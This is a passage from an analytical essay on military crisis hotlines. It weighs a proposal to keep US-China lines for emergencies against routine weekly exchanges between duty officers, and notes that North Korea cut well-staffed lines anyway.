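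Chen, by contrast, wants to keep the existing hotlines for true emergencies, so that Beijing stops seeing them as a way for Washington to escape the consequences of its actions. This can still be compatible with the case for routine use if engineers and duty officers exchange notices every week while calls between ministers stay rare.

No procedure can make a government talk when its leaders believe silence serves them better. The Korean lines had equipment, staff and daily practice, and North Korea cut them anyway. Better procedures will not end the dispute over American patrols near China or stop an attacker from lying, but they can shorten silences caused by confusion, caution or missing instructions. If such silences become rare, a government that still gets no answer will have better reason to think the silence is deliberate.
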